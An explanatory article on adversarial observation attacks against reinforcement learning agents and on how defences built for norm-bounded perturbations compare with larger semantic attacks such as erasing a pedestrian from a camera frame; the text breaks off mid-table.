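# Fair evaluation of attacks on reinforcement learning defences built for a different threat model

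## What are observation attacks and threat models in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and self-driving cars. An observation attack targets an agent that has finished training. The attacker alters the sensor data the agent receives, such as a camera image or a position reading, without changing the world itself. The agent then acts on false information and may choose bad actions. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, along with many defences, most of them designed for an attacker who can change each observation only slightly.

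### The decision process

The standard formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which fully describes the situation. In the video game Pong, the state consists of the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The agent takes an action $a_t$, which in Pong is moving its paddle up or down or keeping it still. The agent then receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$, which in Pong is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. The environment then changes, and $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the chance that $s_{t+1}$ comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

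A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes; $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ when it observes $s$. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Theorists usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Experimenters mostly report the undiscounted total. In Pong, this total ranges from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

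The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ also matters a great deal to attackers, because it shows how much return the agent would lose by taking a worse action. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values of "up" and "down" may differ by a whole point. When the ball is at the far end of the screen, they hardly differ. A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent used in many experiments on this subject, learns an estimate of $Q$ and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

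An observation differs from a state because it can leave out information. A single frame of Pong, for example, does not show which way the ball is travelling, so a DQN commonly takes the last four frames as its input. Much of the attack literature uses the term "state perturbation" even when only the observation changes.

### One step of an observation attack

With an attacker present, a time step runs as follows.

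1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$.
2. The attacker reads $s_t$ and passes the agent a substitute, $\tilde s_t$.
3. The agent draws its action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t)$.
4. The environment pays $R(s_t,a_t)$ and moves on from $s_t$, the true state.

An observation attack changes what the agent observes without changing the environment's real state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that changing pixels in an Atari game does not move anything in the game's simulator. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish observation attacks from attacks on the environment's real state, on the action after the agent has chosen it, and on the reward the agent receives.

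*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first study of observation attacks on trained policies. It used the fast gradient sign method, a technique from image classification. The attacker computes, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would push the network away from its preferred action, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. On four Atari games, shifts of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 in many cases cut the return by half or more. Storing the picture in the usual 8-bit format erases a change that small.

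That method attacks each frame separately. The attacker's real aim concerns the whole episode, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave it the form that most later work has used. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's rule for turning a true state into a false one. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

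subject to

$$\tilde s_t=\nu(s_t)\in B(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The attacker looks for the permitted way of falsifying the observations that gives the agent the lowest expected return. The agent's policy is fixed during the attack, so the attacker faces a decision problem of its own and can learn to solve it by trial and error.

How much the attacker can do then depends on $B(s)$, the set of false observations it may show when the true state is $s$. Without a limit on this set, the problem can become trivial. In Pong, for example, the attacker could show a blank screen for the whole game, and no policy can play from that.

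### Norms, the epsilon ball and the usual budgets

The common way to limit the attacker is to limit distance. Write $\delta=\tilde s-s$ for the list of changes, one number per pixel or sensor reading. A norm turns that list into a single size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in the list, ignoring sign:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

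$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The ball of radius epsilon around $s$ is the set of all observations within that distance,

$$B_\epsilon(s)=\{\tilde s:\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon\},$$

and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker may alter every pixel at once, but none of them by more than $\epsilon$.

The norm determines which changes count as small. Suppose every pixel in an 84 by 84 frame (7,056 pixels) changes by 1/255, one step of 8-bit brightness. The L2 norm of that change is 84/255, or about 0.33. An attacker with that L2 budget could not turn even one pixel from black to white, because doing so has an L2 norm of 1. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the matching L1 budget is about 27.7, enough to turn 27 pixels from black to white. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels. Huang and colleagues tried L1, L2 and L-infinity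 bounds, and in one of their examples the best L1-bounded attack drew a second, fake ball below the real one. A norm bound therefore does not by itself guarantee that an observation keeps its meaning, although an L-infinity bound with a very small $\epsilon$ does rule out fake balls.

That combination became the convention. The Atari budgets in the table below come from the 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and the other budgets come from their 2021 paper. Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated legged robots whose task is to move forward. The agents in the table have no defence, and the last column gives the strongest attack the researchers tried on them.

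| Environment | What the agent observes | L-infinity budget | Return, no attack | Return, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | pixels, scaled 0 to 1 | 1/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway | pixels, scaled 0 to 1 | 1/255 | 34 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 |

A negative return on HalfCheetah means the robot ran backwards. On Pong, changes of one brightness step were enough to make a perfect player lose every point.

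It would be a mistake to read the budget column as a scale of severity. For the robots the researchers apply the norm after normalising the readings, so 0.15 is not a distance in metres or radians, and it has no common unit with 1/255 of a pixel's range. Others do it differently. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its bound to the raw readings, which makes each budget specific to its environment. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set one L2 budget $B$ for the entire episode,

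$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B,$$

so that the attacker can save it up and spend it on the few steps that count. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, still find that budgets, attack settings and reporting differ so much from study to study that claims of robustness are hard to compare.

Recent work still uses the L-infinity ball. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) adopts it because most related work does, and *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes it as the standard model for small, bounded sensor errors. It suits such errors well, since a position reading that is slightly off lies within a small ball around the true value.

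### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide written for work on image classifiers, divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The guide treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one it is unclear which experiments, if any, would refute the claim "this policy is robust". A testable claim would be that the policy keeps a return of at least 15 on Pong against an attacker who knows the network, wants to minimise the return, and may change every pixel of every frame by up to 1/255.

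The attacker usually wants the lowest possible return, as in the formula above, but can have other goals. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) also presents an attack that lures the agent into a state the attacker has chosen. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

The main division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the policy network and all its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker does not, but may still know a lot or a little about the victim. In one black-box setting that Huang and colleagues tried, the attacker knew the game, the training algorithm and the network's architecture, but not the random initialization. In another, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. In both, the attacker trained a separate policy on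 the same game, computed perturbations against that policy, and used them on the victim. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but they still did serious damage in most games.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers. They recommend this because a defender cannot reasonably count on keeping the defence's algorithm secret, a rule known in computer security as Kerckhoffs' principle. They add that a defence that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box one, but not necessarily vice versa.

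Capability covers what the attacker may alter, how much and how often, and what they can read during the episode. An attacker can have a lot of capability but little knowledge. The attacker in the 2026 work on robot controllers has never queried the victim and has only recordings of safe behaviour to learn from, yet reads and rewrites the observation at every control step. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with a good deal of both, who has the policy, all the deployed defences, a clean copy of the environment to practise on, and the true state in real time.

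### Why errors compound over an episode

The guide by Carlini and colleagues concerns classifiers. Mislabelling one image doesn't affect which image a classifier receives next, whereas an agent's mistake changes what it observes later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had already pointed out that for agents that learn by imitation, this dependence on earlier actions violates the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. A mistake can take the agent into situations where it has little practice, and there it is more likely to make another.

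The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a theorem that gives some idea of the scale. Suppose that no permitted change of observation shifts the policy's action probabilities by more than $D$, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no shift) to 1 (no overlap at all). Then the expected discounted return, from any starting state, falls by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D,$$

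where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in front of $R_{\max}D$ is 182. For $\gamma=0.99$, where the agent looks about a hundred steps ahead, it is 19,802. This is a ceiling and not a forecast, and a loose one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1, no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the theorem tells us something only if $D$ is below about 0.01.

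The errors do not come only from fragile neural networks. The 2021 paper has a small grid world in which the agent follows an exactly computed optimal policy, without a neural network. The attacker can only misreport the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring squares, yet this makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach its goal. A policy that remembers past observations gets nearly the full reward against the same attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues make a similar point with two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the agent should take the long one in fog, and making its reactions less sensitive to small changes in the picture will not teach it to do so.

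Errors can compound, but many do no harm. If the paddle moves the wrong way while the ball is far off, the agent has time to correct it. Lin and colleagues exploited this by attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. They did as much damage as an attack on every frame while attacking about a quarter as often. The number of wrong actions, the closest equivalent to a classifier's error rate, is therefore a poor measure of an attack's harm, which should be judged by the return instead.

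### A small-change defence and a large, plausible change

A defence designed for the epsilon ball deals with false observations that lie close to the true one. SHIFT, an attack by Sun and colleagues, uses an image-generating model to produce false frames that look realistic. In their leading example, a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, and the attacker removes the pedestrian from the camera image. The pixels where the pedestrian stood change by far more than 1/255, so the false frame lies well outside the usual ball, but it looks ordinary because most crosswalks are empty most of the time. By contrast, bounded noise of up to 15/255 per pixel in their driving simulator is clearly visible but leaves every pedestrian in place.

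The car drives on, which is the correct action for the scene on its camera. A defence that keeps the policy steady under small changes to the observation has not obviously malfunctioned, because this change was large. The return still collapses, and the passengers and the pedestrian are in danger whatever the size of the change. Whether this result counts against the defence depends first on what its designers promised.

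## What does a norm-bounded defence promise?

A designer can put epsilon into a theorem, into the training objective, or only into the attacks used in the final test. These choices give promises of very different strength. A theorem covers every attacker within the bound, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An objective trains the policy to do well within the bound but does not guarantee that it will. A test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Papers often make all three kinds of claim about the same defence, so one has to look at how the defence works to see which promise it supports.

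### Penalising a change of action

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues limits the lost return in terms of $D$, the furthest that a permitted change of observation can shift the policy's action probabilities. Their defence adds that shift to the training loss as a penalty. For the observations $s$ that the agent collects during training, the SA penalty (SA stands for "state-adversarial") is

$$\mathcal R_{\text{SA}}=\sum_s\;\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big).$$

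Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\kappa$ times this penalty, where $\kappa$ is a weight. In practice $D is usually the KL divergence, another measure of how two distributions differ, which is easier to compute and gives an upper bound on total variation. For a DQN, the penalty is based on the largest amount by which another action's Q-value can exceed the preferred action's anywhere in the ball. It stops falling once the preferred action leads by a small margin throughout the ball.

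On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 376 sensor readings, an ordinary agent's return fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while the return of the best agent trained with the SA penalty fell from 6,624 to 6,074. Agents trained by a simpler method, using attacked observations without any penalty, scored below 250 on Humanoid even when nobody attacked them.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constant in the theorem behind the penalty was wrong. The correct factor is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which raises the multiplier of $R_{\max}D$ from 182 to 200 for $\gamma=0.9$ and from 19,802 to 20,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. They also proved the bound for the average shift over the states the agent visits, which is closer to what the training code minimises than the worst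 shift over all states. The bound is still so loose that a small penalty alone guarantees very little about return.

Choosing a bigger epsilon does not turn the SA penalty into a defence against SHIFT, because the penalty makes sense only while the same action is right for every observation in the ball. Suppose a designer enlarged the ball around a frame with a pedestrian on the crossing until it also contained the same frame with the pedestrian removed. Training would then push the car to act the same way in both cases, so it would either stop at empty crossings or drive at pedestrians.

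### Finding the worst case inside the ball

The maximum in the formula is hard to compute because the ball around a single Atari frame contains too many observations to check. One option is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also a standard attack. PGD starts from an observation in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the penalty, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. It may not find the worst observation, so it can underestimate the penalty.

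Convex relaxation errs the other way, in that it can overestimate how far the network's output can move. It computes limits that the output cannot cross for any observation in the ball, rather than searching for one bad observation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network in place of numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The next layer takes that range as its input, and the process repeats up to the action values.

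Interval arithmetic can give limits wider than the true range. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the limits useless unless the network was trained to keep them tight. When the limits are tight enough to show that the preferred action always has the highest score, they prove that no attacker within the ball can change the agent's action at that observation.

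### Penalising costly mistakes: RADIAL and WocaR

The SA penalty treats every switch of action alike. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, designed RADIAL to concentrate on the switches that cost something. Its loss is a weighted average of the ordinary training loss and an adversarial loss. For a DQN, the adversarial part is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline Q(s,a,\epsilon)+\eta\big)\Big].$$

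Here $a$ is the action the agent took and $y$ runs over the alternatives. $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower limits from interval bound propagation, and $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is the amount by which $a$ is better than $y$ (zero if it is not). The margin $\eta$ is half of $Q_{\text{diff}}$. Suppose moving up in Pong has a value of 1.0 and moving down 0.2, and attacks within the ball can lower the first value to no less than 0.7 and raise the second to no more than 0.5. These limits are 0.2 apart, so an attacker cannot reverse the choice. But the gap is 0.2 short of the margin of 0.4, so the penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the two actions were equally good, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ and the penalty would both be zero, however easily an attacker could swap the actions.

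For PPO, a popular training algorithm that suits robots with continuous actions, RADIAL uses a different method. It constructs a hypothetical policy that gives good actions the lowest probability an attacker could force, and bad actions the highest. The ordinary loss of this policy is an upper bound on the agent's loss at any observation in the ball, and training reduces that bound.

Both SA and RADIAL look at one step at a time, although errors compound over an episode. WocaR-RL, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, tries to account for this. As Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe it, the method trains a second value network, $\underline Q$, towards the target

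$$y_t=R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})}\underline Q(s_{t+1},\hat a).$$

WocaR uses convex relaxation to find the set $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)$, which contains the actions that some observation within the ball could make the agent take. The target at each step includes the worst-case value of the next step, so WocaR can train the network to estimate return under a persistent attacker without running an attack. The policy then favours actions with high worst-case value. WocaR also applies the SA penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would be disastrous.

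SA, RADIAL and WocaR are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Andam and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much return a policy loses to the best attacker in the ball. One bound contains a form of the RADIAL loss, and another contains a form of the WocaR loss. Both also contain the SA penalty, which would explain why combining either method with SA tends to help. These bounds apply only to an attacker who stays within epsilon at every step.

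### The largest error instead of the average: CAR-DQN

Ordinary DQN training reduces the average size of the Bellman error, which is the difference between the agent's value estimate for an action and the sum of the reward it then received and the discounted value of the next state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that minimising the average makes these agents fragile. It constructs a decision problem in which a value function can be arbitrarily close to the true one on average, yet almost every state has a neighbour at which the agent chooses badly. Narrow spikes of error hardly affect the average, but an attacker can exploit them.

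Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore goes after the largest error. On a batch of recorded steps it minimises

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s_i',a')-Q(\tilde s,a_i)\Big|,$$

where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network and the weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for steps with larger errors. The network has to assign the true state's value to every observation nearby. In a comparison on RoadRunner, another Atari game, a DQN trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attacker and 0 under PGD with a budget of 1/255. CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230.

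CAR-DQN also comes with a theorem: the policy that is optimal without an attacker is optimal against the strongest attacker too, so robustness need not cost anything. The theorem rests on a premise, that for every state $s$ and every $\tilde s$ in $B_\epsilon(s)$,

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\tilde s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the true optimal value function. In words, no permitted change turns a state into one that calls for a different action. In general it can fail, and Zhang and colleagues had already constructed a problem in which no single memoryless policy is best from every starting state once an attacker is present.

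Taken literally, the premise is very strong. In a connected state space, steps shorter than epsilon can link any two states, so if no such step changes the best action, the same action is best everywhere. The premise can hold only where states that need different actions lie more than epsilon apart. Atari frames with an epsilon of 1/255 come close to this, because moving the ball by even one pixel changes some brightness values by much more than 1/255. A frame in which an attacker has moved the ball or erased the pedestrian violates the premise. The theorem also concerns the exact $Q^*$, whereas the agent uses a trained approximation.

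### Training against a learned attacker

Zhang et al. (2021) argue that smoothing the network does not fix a policy that is itself bad under false observations, such as that of the grid-world agent that keeps walking into a trap. They propose alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The attacker is a second reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the negative of the first agent's reward. It receives the true state $s$ and outputs changes $\Delta$, and the program moves $s+\Delta$ to a permitted observation in $B_\epsilon(s)$. Training alternates between improving the attacker with the policy fixed and improving the policy with the attacker fixed. They also gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM network.

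ATLA works less well on images, where the attacker must choose a change for every pixel. In PA-ATLA, the attacker chooses only a target action for the agent, and a gradient step is then used to find an observation in the ball that induces that action. Both versions need extra experience from the environment to train the attacker, and Andam and colleagues estimate that ATLA roughly doubles the computation required.

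In principle, the best response to a fixed policy is the worst attacker in the norm ball, so a policy that did well against it would do well against every other attacker in the ball. In practice, the attacker is a network trained for a limited time, and it may not be the worst one. The finished policy has only been trained against a series of such attackers, all confined to the ball.

### A guarantee on the whole episode

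Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, gives a proof about return itself. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy acts on it. If the agent wins with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then against any attacker whose changes have a total L2 norm of at most $B$ over the episode it wins with probability at least

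$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that noise of size $\sigma$ partly hides a change of size $B$. An agent that wins 99% of the time keeps at least 91% if $B=\sigma$, 63% if $B=2\sigma$ and 25% if $B=3\sigma$. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far in the game. For games with more than two possible scores, the same formula applies to the probability of exceeding each score, and adding these up gives a bound on the expected return.

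The formula treats all changes of the same size alike, whatever they do to the meaning of the image, so the guarantee would still hold if an attacker used the budget to black out the ball in one frame. The size of $B$ limits the guarantee. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in each of 100 frames, which the usual Atari convention allows, has a total L2 norm of about 3.3. To guarantee even a 50% chance of winning against that, an agent that wins 99% of the time without an attacker would need $\sigma$ of about 1.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide the picture. The certificate and the usual Atari tests therefore cover quite different attackers, although both are "norm-bounded".

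Kumar and colleagues estimated $p$ by playing 10,000 episodes, so the published bounds hold with 95% confidence. They used a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically after about 100 steps, because the certificates do not scale with the length of the game. They also proved that the formula is the best possible without further assumptions about the game or the policy.

### Purifiers and pessimism

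Purifiers try to recover the true observation before the policy acts. Zhihe Yang and Yunjian Xu's diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP), published in 2024, does this for agents that learn from recorded data. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples, to estimate the true state from the current observation and the recent past. The model trains on clean recordings, with no attacker and no epsilon-ball, but the strengths of noise it learns to remove still reflect an assumption about the size of errors. The attacker's bound appears only in the tests, in which Yang and Xu used random noise and adversarial attacks of several sizes, as well as missing sensor readings.

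DP-DQN is different, though it too contains a diffusion model that has learned from clean data. It belongs to a family of methods that Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng introduced in 2024 under the name belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the basic rule of that family as

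$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\bar s\in B_\epsilon(\tilde s)}Q(\bar s,a).$$

The true state must lie within epsilon of the observation, so the agent considers every candidate $\bar s$ in that range and takes the action with the best worst-case outcome. It also rules out candidates that are inconsistent with its earlier observations and actions. DP-DQN uses its diffusion model to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Epsilon is therefore part of the framework's design, even though the diffusion model can be trained without an attacker.

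The bound also matters when the agent is running. Venkatesh and colleagues separated pessimistic training from pessimistic action choice in small grids and a pole-balancing task, and found that most of the robustness came from the action choice. On a 5 by 5 grid, switching to the pessimistic rule improved the worst return over their set of attackers on 89.6% of 500 training runs. But the agent must know epsilon, or an upper limit on it, to use that rule. If an attacker shows an observation further away than that, the agent chooses its action using a set of candidate states that doesn't include the true one.

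Pessimism can also lower an agent's return when there is no attacker. On the same grid, the average return was 7.35 for ordinary Q-learning and −687 for the pessimistic agent, which often wandered until time ran out. The authors suspect that an error of one square is too large for so small a map. Sun and Zheng's Atari results showed a much smaller drop, such as 19.9 instead of 21 on Pong.

### Proved, optimised for, or tested

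The table sorts the defences by the strongest promise each makes about the agent that is actually running.

| Defence | Where the norm bound enters | Strongest promise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | total L2 budget in the theorem | proved for the return, with 95% confidence |
| SA, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN, with convex relaxation | ball in the training loss | proved for single actions where the limits are tight; return optimised for |
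| SA and CAR-DQN, with PGD | ball in the training loss | optimised for |
| ATLA, PA-ATLA | ball that confines the training attacker | optimised for |
| DP-DQN | ball in the rule for choosing actions | optimised for |
| DMBP | attacks in the experiments | tested |

An ordinary results table can fail to show these differences. Li and colleagues trained two Pong agents with the SA penalty, the first using PGD and the second using convex relaxation. Both kept the perfect score of 21 under PGD attacks of 1/255. The action certification rate is the share of frames at which the computed limits prove that no permitted change can alter the action. It was 0 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second. The first agent may be just as robust, but its score is evidence only about the attacks tested.

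A rate just below 1 does not guarantee the return either. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the proof fails at a single step, the agent may take a different action there and reach states nobody has checked. Even a perfect rate covers only the episodes the researchers ran. Oikarinen and colleagues refuse to call RADIAL a "certified defense", a common name for methods of this type, because it cannot provide certificates on unseen data.

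Tests can also use larger perturbations than an agent was trained to resist. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Pong agents for a budget of 1/255 and attacked them with larger budgets. The SA agent scored 21 at 3/255 but fell to −19.75 at 5/255, where RADIAL still scored 21. On RoadRunner, RADIAL's score fell from 44,445 at 1/255 to 23,820 at 5/255. Robustness beyond the training budget is useful, but the training objective does not require it, and it varies from game to game.

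### What the papers say about their scope

The formal model of Zhang and colleagues allows any set $B(s)$ and does not mention a norm. They add that the set usually contains neighbouring states, such as readings within a sensor's error, so that the observation is "still meaningful (yet not accurate)". The set becomes an L-infinity ball only in the experiments. The definition also allows $B(s)$ to include frames with pedestrians erased, but the method does not cover them.

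Oikarinen and colleagues are more ambitious and more explicit. They write that RADIAL "can be easily extended to semantic perturbations", and give rotations and changes of colour or brightness as examples. Their conclusion lists contrast and brightness as future work, and their limitations section says that they address only norm-bounded changes. The extension is plausible for their examples. One could replace the norm ball with a set such as all brightness shifts up to some limit, and compute the network's output range over that set. But a darker picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, and the car should still stop. "Semantic" in this sense does not include changing what is on the road, and the paper's experiments do not test even the milder changes that it does include.

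*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the CAR-DQN paper, makes the strongest claim of generality. It builds the premise about unchanged best actions into the definition of the decision problem and describes the result as universally applicable to attacks on observations. The supporting experiments use FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD, which both make small changes, so they are fair evidence for small perturbation balls. The premise does not hold universally, because an attacker who may erase the pedestrian can break it at will.

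Venkatesh and colleagues state the scope of their defence most clearly. They required every attack in their experiments to stay within the ball, and they mention diffusion-based attacks like SHIFT only to say that "nothing in the tables speaks to them". They do not claim that their defence would withstand SHIFT, and they do not treat its existence as a refutation of their results. Two of the three authors, Sun and Zheng, had worked on SHIFT.

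## Which attacks go beyond the norm bound, and what limits them instead?

Whether an attack goes beyond the norm bound depends on the norm. An attack that completely changes a few pixels exceeds the usual L-infinity bound, but under other norms it may be a smaller change than faint noise across the whole image.

### A moved ball and a noisy frame

This example uses invented numbers. A game like Pong has frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The ball covers four pixels and is 0.6 brighter than the background. One attacker moves the ball to an empty part of the screen, which darkens four pixels by 0.6 and brightens four others by 0.6. Another attacker leaves the ball in place and shifts every pixel up or down by 15/255.

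| Measure of change | Moved ball | Noise of 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 8 | 7,056 |
| L-infinity | 0.6 | 0.059 |
| L2 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| L1 | 4.8 | 415 |

The moved ball is ten times as large a change as the noise in the L-infinity norm, but the noise is about three times larger in the L2 norm and more than eighty times larger in the L1 norm. An L-infinity budget that allowed the moved ball would hardly limit the attacker, who could change every pixel by 0.6, enough to erase this game's screen and redraw it. An L2 budget of 1.7 also allows the moved ball, but it rules out uniform noise above about 5/255. None of these norms measures whether the ball is in the wrong place, which is what matters to the player.

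### What a limit is for

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which deals with models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, represents a semantic attack by replacing the sum $\tilde s=s+\delta$ with $\tilde s=g(s,\delta)$, where $g$ is an image generator. A small $\delta$ then no longer guarantees a small change in the image, so limiting the attacker requires something other than a bound on the size of $\delta$.

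A sensible limit on an attack depends on what the attacker has to get past. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines several real security problems. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the audience only needs to follow the fight. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera with guards nearby can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no human observer to fool. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the attacker's change had to be indistinguishable from the original, which is the usual justification for a small norm bound. They add that norms are a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures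 it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

Policies also differ from classifiers in that an attacker can change the content of an observation and still cause a real mistake. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an "unrestricted adversarial example" for a classifier by three conditions, without a norm bound on the image. The conditions are that people still give the altered image its original label, that the classifier gives it a different one, and that people's average rating of how real it looks changes by no more than a set tolerance. The first condition is essential for a classifier because if an attacker paints out a cat and the classifier stops reporting a cat, the classifier is right. But if an attacker paints a pedestrian out of a driving policy's camera image, the pedestrian is still on the crossing, so the policy makes a real mistake if it doesn't stop.

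### Small edits to the whole picture

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used ordinary image edits in place of computed noise. The attacker chooses an edit and its strength for each game and applies it to every frame, without needing the policy network or its Q-values. The simplest edit changes contrast and brightness:

$$\hat s(i,j)=\alpha\,s(i,j)+\beta.$$

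Other edits blur the frame (each pixel takes the median of its neighbourhood), rotate it, shift it, tilt its perspective or add blocky compression artefacts.

Korkmaz limits these edits by a perceptual distance called LPIPS. LPIPS feeds the original and edited images through a network trained to recognise objects, rescales the activations in several layers and adds up the squared differences between them. Korkmaz calls an edit a "high-sensitivity direction" if its LPIPS distance is at most $\epsilon$ in every state and the return falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its normal value. The table gives the settings for Pong. Its last row is for a norm-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that makes the agent prefer another action.

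| Change to the Pong frame | Setting | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | corners move by up to 3 pixels | 0.014 |
| Blur | 3 by 3 pixels | 0.035 |
| Rotation | 3 degrees | 0.102 |
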